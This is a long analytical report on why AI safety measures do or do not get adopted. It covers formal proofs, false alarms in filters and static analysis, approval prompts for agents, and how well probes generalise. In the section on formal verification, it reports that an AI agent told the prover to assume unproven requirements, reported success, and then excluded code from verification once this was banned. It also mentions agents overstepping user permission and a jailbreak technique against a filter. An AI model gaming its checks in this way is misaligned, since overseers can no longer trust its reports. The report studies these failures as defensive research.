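The case for formal methods is much stronger now that AI can write the proofs. By 2026, AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of hard theorems, and they can write proofs about programs in the same way. An ordinary program checks every step and rejects the proof if the AI has made a mistake, so nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning.

Donaldson had no experience with Lean, a proof-checking language, but used one of the leading models of late 2025 to complete a sizeable proof in it, and describes those models as a step change. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs for more than thirty algorithms, including a notoriously intricate one for analysing networks. People still had to supervise, particularly when the work needed to change direction.

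*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) provides the best figures on how much human time formal verification takes. AI agents wrote and verified nearly all of a 77,700-line collection of security software. For one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, Philipp spent about six hours supervising, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. That is a fortyfold saving in human time, or about twentyfold after counting review and preparing instructions for the agent.

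Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a larger saving from translating a textbook's 1,276 statements between two proof languages. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) instead estimates what AI developers would charge for work on the scale of seL4 by multiplying seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals by an average of $12.60 each.

| Work | Cost with AI | Comparison without AI | Main weakness of the comparison |
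|---|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM (Philipp) | About 6 hours of supervision | About 6 weeks for a junior developer | One case, which Philipp calls illustrative |
| Textbook translation (Theorem Labs) | About 2 person-days | About 2.75 person-years | The company estimated the manual effort; not production software |
| seL4's proof goals | $0.9–1.8 million in model fees | About 20 person-years | Nobody has done it; the price comes from mathematics problems |

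At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the original seL4 proof would have cost $4 million, so the last row implies that the cost fell only by a factor of two to four, excluding human supervision. The first two rows count human time, which has fallen much faster than the total cost. FrodoKEM's proof also covered far less than seL4's. It showed that the program would never crash or read outside its memory, but not that it computed the right result.

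Proofs now seem to take much less human work for code that suits the tools, but none of these comparisons gives a reliable figure for software in general. Maintenance should take less work too. Donaldson cites growing evidence that language models are good at repairing proofs after a program changes, which would weaken the 1979 objection. Microsoft is already verifying its main cryptographic library while engineers keep optimising it, according to a presentation by Lean (2026), and one of the people involved said they were verifying code faster than they could write it.

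AI helps less with model checking, because the number of possible states still grows explosively as a system gets larger.

### The specification remains

One of Philipp's programs passed every proof but still had a bug. The program implemented SSH, a protocol for connecting securely to another computer. SSH makes its encryption keys by combining several values in a fixed order, and the AI agent swapped two of them. The proofs covered only crashes and similar errors, so the specification did not include the order. The connection appeared to start correctly, and the bug showed up only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation written by other people.

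The agent also tried to avoid difficult proofs. When it could not prove some requirements of another program, it told the prover to assume they were true and reported success. After Philipp noticed and banned this, the agent began excluding pieces of code from verification instead. A proof checker catches false steps, but a person or another tool has to make sure that the agent is still proving the right thing.

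Having AI write the specification as well can be useful. The system described in *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) did so with almost no human involvement, producing more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three existing programs and finding real bugs in a drone autopilot. But an AI that works out the specification from the code may simply describe what the code does, including its mistakes, a criticism that *FM-Agent* (2026) makes of an earlier system. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) still considers the effort of writing specifications a fundamental constraint on adoption, and notes that the usual tools offer little help in judging whether a specification captures what people meant.

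Even a good specification leaves out some of the software a program depends on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified compression program and finding a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the program needs in order to run but the proof did not cover.

For AI safety, proofs that take less work will help most with the software around the model. Donaldson is working on a verified version of the software that runs language models for many customers at once. This software has an unusually clean specification, because the model's weights and the text so far determine the calculation for the next token. Verifying it could prevent crashes and stop one customer's data from leaking to another. Verification would not make the model's answers safer, since the software would be correct as long as it reproduced what the model computes,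 including harmful advice.

Making proofs easier to produce could also make it easier to integrate sandboxes, permission checks and interpreters like CaMeL's, because engineers can write down the rules these systems follow. It would help much less with a chatbot's refusals, because there is no agreed definition of harm.

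## False alarms: when a safety tool interrupts legitimate work

Static analysis takes much less work than proving a program correct, because it looks for common kinds of mistake and doesn't need a specification of what the program should do. But it also raises false alarms, and programmers who get too many stop reading the warnings. AI filters have a similar problem when they flag harmless requests. In the adoption condition, *F* stands for the burden of these false alarms.

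### Why some errors are unavoidable

Suppose a static analysis tool reads this code:

```
if paid:
    receipt = make_receipt()
update_records()
if paid:
    print(receipt.number)
```

A simple tool treats each `if` as though it could go either way, so it checks a run in which the program never makes the receipt but still tries to print its number, and it warns about a missing receipt. The fault is real if `update_records` can change `paid`, perhaps through a long series of other functions. Otherwise, that run can't happen and the warning is a false alarm. A better tool would follow those functions to check whether `paid` can change.

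No tool can tell for every program whether it ever divides by zero, however. If one could, someone could give it a program that runs another program, P, and then divides by zero. The division happens only if P finishes, so the tool's answer would also reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work that out for every P.

A static analysis tool that always gives an answer must be wrong about some programs. Its designers can have it warn about uncertain cases, which causes false alarms, or not warn about them, which misses faults. In *Why do or why don't software developers use static analysis tools?*, Umann and Porkoláb (2025) call it theoretically impossible to eliminate both kinds of error.

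### What programmers complained about

Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 programmers, most of them from one large company. All 20 thought the tools were worth using. But 14 complained about the output, including false positives and the sheer number of warnings. One programmer described a long list of warnings as "a bunch of junk to sift through". Nineteen said that many tools didn't explain the problem well enough for them to judge or fix it.

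These complaints are hard to separate, because a false alarm wastes more time when the programmer can't tell what it means. Some of the 20 programmers thought they would mind the false alarms less if the tools presented them better. All 20 had used such tools, so the study can't show why other programmers never try one.

Christakis and Bird (2016) surveyed 375 programmers at Microsoft for *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*. The programmers' biggest complaint about program analysis tools was that the wrong checks were turned on by default, followed by badly written warnings and then false positives. Missed faults ranked near the bottom of their complaints. Nine in ten programmers would accept a tool if 5% of its warnings were false, but only about a quarter would accept 20%.

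When Christakis and Bird asked programmers to choose between fewer false alarms and fewer missed faults, 50.7% chose fewer missed faults. Programmers see every false alarm but seldom learn what a tool has missed, so their complaints probably understate how much they care about misses. Only 9% had used analysis tools and then stopped, most commonly because their team no longer required the tools.

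People who use tools specifically to find security flaws may tolerate more false alarms. Umann and Porkoláb discuss a 2024 survey in which users who changed their security tool's settings turned checks on more often than off.

### Selling a research tool

Coverity began as a university research project, and its creators started selling it in 2002. As Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) recall in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, the researchers had been their own users. They would invent some checks, run them on a few million lines of code and publish the number of bugs. Customers knew much less about the tool, had little interest in learning, and typically called any confusing message a false positive. One programmer, shown several places where a program wrote past the end of an array, insisted that the C standard allows writing one place too far. (It doesn't.)

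When more than about 30% of the warnings were false, customers began to ignore the tool. They then dismissed complicated but real bugs as false alarms too, which lowered their trust further. The first few warnings mattered most. If about three in a row were false, people tended to decide the tool was no good.

Coverity aimed for a false-positive rate below 20%, and usually chose to miss bugs rather than raise more false alarms. For many years it left out checks for concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. Coverity could find these errors without much difficulty but couldn't explain them to many of its customers. The product was therefore worse than the research version in some ways, but about 700 customers had licensed it by the end of 2009.

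### Google's three failures

Google had a similar experience with FindBugs, a free tool for Java. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes three failed attempts to get Google's programmers to use it. In 2006, Google ran FindBugs every night and posted the results on a web page that few people visited. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%, because many of the bugs were real but too minor to be worth fixing.

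Google then put the warnings into code review, where a colleague checks each change before it joins the main code. The warnings were hard to miss there, but too many were unhelpful, and programmers lost confidence in the tool. Members of the same team also saw different warnings because each person had their own settings. Google dropped this arrangement in 2011 when it replaced its review software.

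The later system, which most of Google's engineers use daily, began with a stricter definition of failure. Google counts a warning as an *effective false positive* if the programmer does nothing useful in response, even if the fault is real. One check drew about one complaint a week from people who thought it was wrong. The check was right every time, but its message was unclear. The team rewrote the message, and the complaints stopped.

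Google now shows warnings in two main places, with different limits:

- Some checks stop the program from compiling. These must have no effective false positives, and Google fixes every existing case in its code before turning one on.
- Other checks add comments during code review, where up to 10% may be effective false positives. Programmers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful", and the team turns off a check that gets too many complaints until its author improves it.

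Sadowski chose the 10% limit somewhat arbitrarily, but it seems to suit Google's programmers. In early 2018 they clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. Some people presumably ignore bad warnings without clicking anything, so the true share of unhelpful warnings is probably higher.

### Facebook's change of timing

Facebook's Infer tool is the best comparison because the analysis stayed the same. Distefano and colleagues (2019) explain in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* that Infer first ran overnight on the company's whole Android code base. The team picked 20 to 30 problems and assigned them to the programmers who seemed best able to fix them. Almost nobody fixed them, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false.

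The team then had Infer comment on new changes during code review, and programmers fixed over 70% of the problems it reported. Facebook's programmers gave two main reasons why warnings work better at this stage than later. A warning that arrives the next day forces them to stop their current work and remember how other code works. It may also go to the wrong person, since whoever caused the problem may have left the company.

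This wasn't a controlled experiment. The overnight list was short and covered old code, while the review comments covered only problems that a programmer had just introduced. Old code has already survived testing and use, so its remaining faults tend to matter less. (Google's programmers considered 74% of the problems caught at compile time to be real, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the main code base.) Still, a rise from near zero to over 70% is too large to dismiss.

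Google's third attempt shows that good timing isn't enough if the warnings are bad. Better analysis doesn't seem to explain why either company succeeded, since Google used mostly simple checks and Facebook used the same sophisticated checks that its programmers had earlier ignored.

Facebook also tolerates more false alarms when a fault could affect security or privacy. Its security tool, Zoncolan, can send a warning to an on-call security engineer, who decides whether to raise it with the programmer. This protects the programmer from some false alarms, much as the second classifier in Anthropic's cascade protects users from the first classifier's mistakes.

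### False alarms when harm is rare

The harmful exchanges that AI filters look for are much rarer than bugs. A hypothetical service handles 100 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. The table compares two false-positive rates for this filter, close to the refusal rates Anthropic measured for its 2025 and 2026 filters.

| | 0.38% false positives | 0.05% false positives |
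|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges blocked | 950 | 950 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | About 380,000 | About 50,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | About 1 in 400 | About 1 in 54 |

Even with the better filter, nearly all blocks are mistakes. Catching every harmful exchange would barely help, because still only about 1 block in 51 would be correct. For half the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block no more than about one harmless exchange in 100,000.

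The programmers' limits of 10% or 20% refer to the share of *warnings* that are false, while the table gives the share of *harmless exchanges* that are flagged, so the two can't be compared directly. By the programmers' measure, 98% of the better filter's alarms are false, and Coverity's customers would have given up on it. An AI filter can still be tolerable because the average user runs into it only once in 2,000 exchanges and never sees other users' false alarms.

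A developer that looks only at the average rate of mistaken blocks could miss that the filter blocks some users far more often than others. Suppose all 50,000 mistaken blocks fell on biologists and security engineers who together sent a million of the day's harmless exchanges. The filter would then block 5% of those exchanges. If an agent needed 20 exchanges to finish a task, and each had an independent 5% chance of being blocked, the filter would interrupt about 64% of tasks.

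### Who gets blocked

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When it announced a narrower filter in August, Anthropic said the broad block had been deliberate and that it had expected many false positives. The alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the filter should catch, with advice from outside experts, and retrained it. In tests, the new version blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, so most of the original blocks were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. The company checked that the new filter still generally catches dangerous requests, but it didn't publish the share it misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the drop came entirely from better accuracy or partly from accepting more risk.

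The change mainly helps people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and doctors with clinical ones. Fable 5 still blocks much of virology, toxicology and molecular design, where legitimate and dangerous work can look the same. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Even when it expanded its support for scientists, Anthropic kept biology and chemistry researchers on its less capable Opus models.

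Security researchers have similar complaints. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that simple jobs such as analysing code set off Fable 5's filters. It also describes the filters as based on keywords, whereas Anthropic describes a probe followed by a language model. The researchers could still be right that simple jobs set off the filters, even if they are wrong about how the filters work. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that people doing even routine security work should expect the filter to activate often.

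The filter also checks files, search results and anything else the model reads, so it can block a request because of text the user never typed. To discourage people from repeatedly testing the filter, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces anything. It charges only in the categories with the fewest false positives, such as biology, and not in cybersecurity, but a biologist may still have to pay for a false alarm.

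This evidence doesn't show how often filters block legitimate biologists or security researchers. It consists mostly of complaints from the people with the worst experiences and statements from companies that want to sell the models.

### Weaker models and trusted access

Anthropic's own apps send most requests blocked on Fable 5 to an Opus model by default, rather than refusing them, and notify the user. This makes a false alarm much less disruptive, since someone asking a harmless question usually still gets a good answer. The fallback is less useful to a drug researcher who needs the stronger model. If the user switches back to Fable 5, the filter may be triggered again because the original request is still in the conversation.

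A safety filter is harder to design if users are told when it intervenes. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Anthropic explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and have very few false positives. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected Fable 5's original, secret safeguard against building competing models to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company later called its choice to keep the safeguard secret "the wrong tradeoff".

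Secrecy also makes it harder to fix the remaining mistakes. Google's system depends on programmers clicking "Not useful", but someone who doesn't know about a safeguard can't report that it went wrong.

Developers also let some people through the filter after checking who they are, as OpenAI does for security work through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI acknowledged that while it was still adjusting its automatic monitors, they might affect legitimate security professionals.

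In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks GPT-5.5 for a working attack on a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. By default, the system flags the request, or the model refuses and offers something safer, such as a program that checks whether a website has the flaw. If the user is verified, the model builds a vulnerable test server and the attack.

Verifying users gives the developer information that the request doesn't contain. It makes a harmful purpose less likely and misuse easier to trace, though it can't prove good intentions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to extend access to its cyber tools to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations. Anthropic has since started a verification programme for life scientists.

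These programmes probably work best for people with an employer who can vouch for them. A student or an independent researcher may do equally legitimate work but find it much harder to prove. Criminals can also steal a verified account, so the developer still needs some monitoring.

### When a single miss could be catastrophic

Anthropic defends its strict launch filter on the grounds that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic. A simple calculation shows when this argument works. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *m* the harm that blocking it would prevent if so, and *a* the cost of blocking it if it is harmless. The developer should block when

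*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *a*

which is the same as

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *m*)

Suppose a false alarm costs $1 and a miss costs $99. The developer should then block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If a miss costs $1 million instead, the threshold drops to about one chance in a million. In the earlier example, the worse filter blocked 400 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. Even that filter is worth using if a miss is more than 400 times as bad as a false alarm, and helping someone make a biological weapon could easily be that much worse than wrongly blocking a student's request.

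This doesn't justify every increase in strictness. Suppose a stricter setting would catch ten more harmful exchanges a day but block 100,000 more harmless ones. The developer should judge the change by these additional blocks alone. It is worthwhile only if missing a harmful exchange is more than 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Retraining the filter may be better than moving the threshold, because it can reduce both kinds of error.

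The argument is also weaker if the harm prevented, *m*, is smaller than it first appears. Blocking a request achieves little if the attacker can rephrase it or get the answer from another model, or would fail anyway for lack of laboratory skills. Anthropic answers that Fable 5 could give attackers significant help they couldn't find elsewhere. The harm from a false alarm, *a*, can also be much greater than annoyance. A filter that delays a new medicine could lead to deaths, and Anthropic itself considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good.

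Nobody can measure these harms well, so reasonable people could choose very different thresholds for biology. Sending a doubtful request to a weaker model is easier to justify than refusing it, because the fallback reduces *a*. Trusted access reduces *p* for the people it covers, so the same formula can justify blocking a stranger's request and answering an identical one from a verified researcher.

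The harm a safety tool's errors do to a company can differ from the harm they do to society. A miss hurt Anthropic in 2026, when a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the model returned in July with a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. A security researcher whose harmless request gets blocked can't do the company nearly as much harm as those export controls.

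## User burden: optional protections and safe defaults

Some protections require effort from their users every day. Many people don't make that effort, so the harm avoided in practice (*B* in the adoption condition) can be close to zero even when the technology is sound.

### Email encryption that people couldn't operate

PGP is a program that encrypts email. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that user, and a private key, which decrypts it. The private key can also sign a message to show who sent it. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested PGP 5.0, which they chose because its interface was good by the standards of ordinary software.

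The study's twelve participants all had experience with email. Each played a political campaign coordinator who had 90 minutes to send the candidate's secret itinerary to five colleagues, signed and encrypted. They had to create a pair of keys, publish the public one, fetch the colleagues' public keys and encrypt the message with those. Participants had the manuals, and an experimenter posing as the colleagues emailed them when something went wrong.

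Only four of the twelve sent correctly encrypted mail to the whole team. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe the program had encrypted it automatically. Seven encrypted the message with their own public key, so their colleagues couldn't read it. Another participant created a new key pair for each colleague. The program's pictures of keys and padlocks didn't show that, unlike a door, a message is locked with one key and unlocked with another.

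Whitten and Tygar argued that good general design isn't enough for security software. People want to send email, not manage keys, so they won't look for the right setting. They also may not notice a mistake, and they can't take back a leaked secret.

Twelve beginners are a small sample, and practice would have helped them. But the problem persisted with newer software. In a 2015 study of Mailvelope, which adds PGP to webmail, nine of ten pairs of participants failed to exchange encrypted messages, BuzzFeed News reported. Only one of those nine pairs managed to swap public keys.

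### Passwords

Companies often blame users for such failures. In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) collected 139 questionnaires and interviewed 30 people at two companies about their passwords. They concluded that the password rules caused much of the insecure behaviour. Half the respondents reported writing their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. One employee wrote passwords down because the company required a new one every month. Others used a series such as name1, name2 and name3, but mixed up the numbers and had to write those down too.

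The security departments told employees very little because they believed secrecy made the system safer. Employees therefore made up their own ideas about the threats, and one thought a wife's maiden name would be a good password because a stranger was unlikely to guess it. Most people took care when they could see a threat for themselves.

### When ignoring advice is rational

Adams and Sasse hoped that better communication and design would bring users round. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued instead that users are often right to ignore security advice. Everyone who follows the advice spends time on it, but only a few would ever have come to harm. Advice is worthwhile only if

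cost of following it < Δ*p* × *H*

where Δ*p* is the reduction in a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim and *H* is the harm to a victim.

Herley applied this to phishing, in which criminals use a fake website to steal passwords. The usual advice is to read web addresses carefully. Herley used an estimate that phishing catches 0.37% of users a year, and assumed that each victim spends 10 hours, or 600 minutes, sorting it out. (American banks generally refund the money.) The average user therefore loses

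0.0037 × 600 = 2.22 minutes a year

Following advice to read addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year. Even if this prevented every phishing attack, it would take up 164 times as much of people's time as phishing does. To save as much time as it uses, the reading would have to take no more than about a third of a second a day.

The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed, but a reader commenting on Schneier (2009), *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice*, pointed out that phishing would become more lucrative and more common if nobody checked addresses. The 0.37% figure reflects conditions in which some people do. The objection is fair, but it doesn't justify the advice, because phishing would have to catch about 61% of users every year before spending a minute a day checking addresses was worth it.

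An average hides the people at high risk. In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (2018), Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson set up an imitation bank where participants could keep up to $5 of real money. The bank "hacked" accounts at random, with a probability of 1%, 20% or 50%, and told participants their risk. It also offered two-factor authentication, which requires a code from the user's phone as well as a password, and told participants whether this would stop 50% or 90% of the attacks.

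In the first round, 48% of participants made the choice that was better once the value of their time was counted, and 58% did in the second. In the riskiest accounts, the figures were 63% and 75%. Participants responded to risk, though far from perfectly, and users outside the study aren't told the odds.

Redmiles and colleagues then estimated the weekly effect of two-factor authentication on 1,000 workers at an online job site. If everyone used it, the workers would spend $275 worth of time to avoid $148 in losses, but if only those who stood to gain used it, they would spend $32 worth of time to avoid $128 in losses. The estimates rest on arbitrary risk levels, but the pattern is plausible. It supports Herley's case against blanket advice while showing that some people should use two-factor authentication.

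### Encryption without a decision

Two kinds of encryption did reach nearly everyone, and in both cases the user had almost nothing to do.

The first is HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. A site needs a certificate to use it, and for years most owners had to buy one and renew it by hand. Another of Schneier's readers complained in 2009 that browsers made a site that encrypted its pages without paying for a certificate look less secure than one with no encryption.

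In late 2015, the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began issuing free HTTPS certificates that software could obtain and renew automatically. Google Chrome began labelling unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers "not secure" in January 2017, and extended the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018. HTTPS rose from about 30–45% of Chrome traffic in 2015 to 95–99% by 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome to Make HTTPS Mandatory by Default in 2026*.

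Free certificates and labels don't fully explain the growth in encrypted web traffic. More than half of the pages loaded in desktop Chrome were already encrypted by November 2016 (Google, 2016), before the first of these labels appeared. Large sites also count for much more than small ones in traffic figures. Google now considers the labels insufficient because many people don't notice them, according to 9to5Google's *Google says 5-10% of web traffic still HTTP*. The labels probably worked mainly on site owners, who didn't want their customers to see one.

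Google's next step was a warning that appears before Chrome opens an unencrypted public site. DIGIT reported that Google planned to turn it on in April 2026 for more than a billion people who already used Chrome's enhanced protection, and in October for other users. Cloudwards' *Google Chrome Will Make HTTPS Default in October 2026* describes a trial in which the warning appeared on fewer than 3% of page visits. In 2015 it would have interrupted more than half of page visits, and people would have learned to click through it, as programmers do with bad warnings.

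The second success is WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, not the company. None of its messages had this protection before November 2014, when WhatsApp began adding it to text messages on Android phones. In April 2016, WhatsApp switched it on for all messages and calls between people with the latest version of the app. The app had about a billion users, and the share of their messages that were encrypted rose from zero to nearly all in under two years.

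PGP users had to create, publish and fetch keys, but WhatsApp does all that for its users. They give up a little security in return, because they rely on the company to pass on the right keys unless they compare a code with the person they are messaging. This is a good trade for most people by Herley's test, because the encryption takes almost none of their time, so even a small benefit justifies it.

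### Approving what an agent does

AI agents have brought the old problem back. An agent working on someone's computer can delete files or leak secrets, so many products ask the user to approve risky steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask before every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and a later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

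Approving commands doesn't prove that users were careless, since most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve those too. But users rejected 39% of the longer plans Claude proposed, so they were capable of saying no. Many had also stopped looking at prompts altogether, with a quarter of interactive sessions starting in a mode that skips them.

Anthropic had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

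The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care, and Anthropic wanted to promote the classifier. But even if real programmers were three times as attentive, they would catch only about 41%. Anthropic's figures from real use are less convincing. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, and perhaps people with riskier work preferred to approve each step.

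The replacement, called auto mode, lets the agent freely read files and edit those in its project. A classifier checks other actions, first with a quick yes-or-no judgement and then with longer reasoning only for those it flags. It receives the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A separate probe checks the material the agent reads for planted instructions.

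In Anthropic's earlier tests, this system wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. A false alarm usually causes little disruption because the agent tries another way to do the job, but the user has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The system also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. It usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user, for example by treating a request to tidy up code as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

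Auto mode began as an optional preview in March 2026. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions, and stopped charging those users for the classifier's computation. Web certificates had also become free at about the same time as they became automatic.

### Counting the interruptions

If people approve nearly everything, a defence that rarely has to ask them is more valuable than it looks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, proposed measuring this. They count only *consequential* actions, such as sending an email, and ask how many the agent can take safely without a person's approval. One of their measures is

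completion rate at *k* = tasks completed with at most *k* approvals each / all tasks

The other measure is the total number of approvals on completed tasks. Suppose an agent tries ten tasks and completes eight: five without asking, two with one approval each and one with four. Its completion rate is 50% at *k* = 0, 70% at *k* = 1 and 80% at *k* = 4, and the completed tasks took six approvals in total.

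Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests were unfair to strict defences such as FIDES and CaMeL. Those tests gave the protected agent no approvals, but let the unprotected agent act as if somebody had approved every step. The table compares four agents on AgentDojo, all using OpenAI's o3-mini model. The basic agent asks before every consequential action. The second adds data labels and asks only when an action breaks a rule. FIDES also hides untrusted text from the planning model, and Prudentia, the researchers' own design, tells that model the rules so it can take them into account when planning.

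| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user approves the email once rather than approving ten steps. This lets a strict defence handle the kind of task that CaMeL can't plan for.

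The calculation assumes that the person always decides correctly, which is hard to believe given Anthropic's experiment. Fewer prompts should help people stay alert, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Vouching for a whole email also makes each click riskier, because one careless approval lets in any instructions an attacker has hidden in it. The labels protect only against outside attackers, so a person or a classifier still has to catch the agent's own mistakes.

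### Guardrails as an optional extra

For application builders, as for PGP's users, security is a secondary goal. They want a product that answers customers or books travel, and a missing guardrail doesn't show in a demonstration. In FIDES, a builder who forgets to label a data source gets no protection from that source, much like the participant who wrongly thought PGP had encrypted the message.

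There seems to be no public count of how many builders turn on the optional guardrails that agent platforms offer. The best hint comes from the AI Agent Index, in which only seven of the 30 products had a documented defence against prompt injection.

Evidence from individual users suggests that only some builders will use optional guardrails. In Redmiles and colleagues' first round, 51% of participants turned on two-factor authentication, although the bank asked each of them directly and explained the risk. A smaller share of builders will probably turn on a module that they have to find in the documentation. Claude Code's permission prompts were on by default, but 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

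In August, auto mode was still optional for Anthropic's enterprise customers and for those using Claude through the developer interface or other companies' clouds. Anthropic wanted to give administrators time to review the change, which is reasonable, since an unexpected block could break a company's product. But the customers with the most to protect had to turn it on themselves. Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default for these customers too.

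### Who can set a default

WhatsApp could encrypt everyone's messages because it controlled the app and the servers. Nobody controls email that way, so a provider that encrypted every message would send unreadable text to people whose software couldn't decrypt it. That is why PGP's problem has lasted. The web has no single owner either, but a few browser makers had enough influence over millions of sites to get a similar result.

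The developer of a hosted model is in WhatsApp's position because it can put a classifier in front of every request, while the developer of an open-weight model can only recommend one.

The companies that host open-weight models, and the programmers who write popular software for running them, could follow the browser makers by including a filter against prompt injection and leaving it on unless the builder removes it. Many builders would probably keep it, since they don't want attackers to take over their agents. A default filter against dangerous requests would offer less protection, because the person it is meant to stop is often the one running the model and can switch it off.

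## Evaluation mismatch: why results in papers do not predict results in use

Before adopting a defence, a developer has to estimate how much harm it will prevent and how serious its drawbacks will be, often starting from published test results. Even accurate results can mislead, because the test inputs may differ from real traffic, the attackers in the test may not adapt to the defence, the threat model may include abilities that real attackers lack, or the measurements may leave out drawbacks.

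### Short prompts and long prompts

Google encountered the problem of unrealistic inputs while building its Gemini probes. Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes on short prompts because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. But Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, such as a request attached to several codebases. A linear probe that averaged its scores missed 14% of the cyberattack requests in short prompts and 99% of those in long ones.

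Some small numbers show why. Suppose a probe scores every ordinary token −1 and every token of a harmful passage +5, and flags a prompt if the average is above zero. A ten-token prompt with four harmful tokens gets

(4 × 5 + 6 × (−1)) / 10 = 1.4

so the probe flags it. If the same four tokens are in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is

(4 × 5 + 996 × (−1)) / 1,000 = −0.98

and the prompt gets through. Using the highest score instead of the average fixes this, because the highest score is 5 in both cases.

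But an ordinary token will occasionally get a high score by accident. If that happens once in 100,000 tokens, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens has only a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, while a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens will almost certainly cause one. The probe that Google's team chose for further experiments is a compromise. It averages the scores within each run of ten neighbouring tokens and then takes the highest of those averages. In the example, the run containing the harmful passage still scores 1.4, but a run with one accidental 5 and nine ordinary tokens scores −0.4. (The real probe also learns how much weight to give each token.)

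The table compares this design with simpler ones and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily in its average.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Attention probe, highest score | 8.4% | 0% | 44.0% |
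| Chosen probe, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Judged by the first column alone, the four probes look fairly similar, but two would have been nearly useless on long prompts, and a third would have blocked almost half of the harmless ones.

### What else Google tested

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on a wider range of inputs than earlier work did. These included real user traffic with personal information removed, and harmless security questions that look like attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax data breach worked. They also included conversations that become malicious only after several turns, and similar ones that never do. The team set each probe's threshold using ordinary non-programming traffic, then tested the probe on programming traffic, so that it couldn't do well just by fitting one kind of user.

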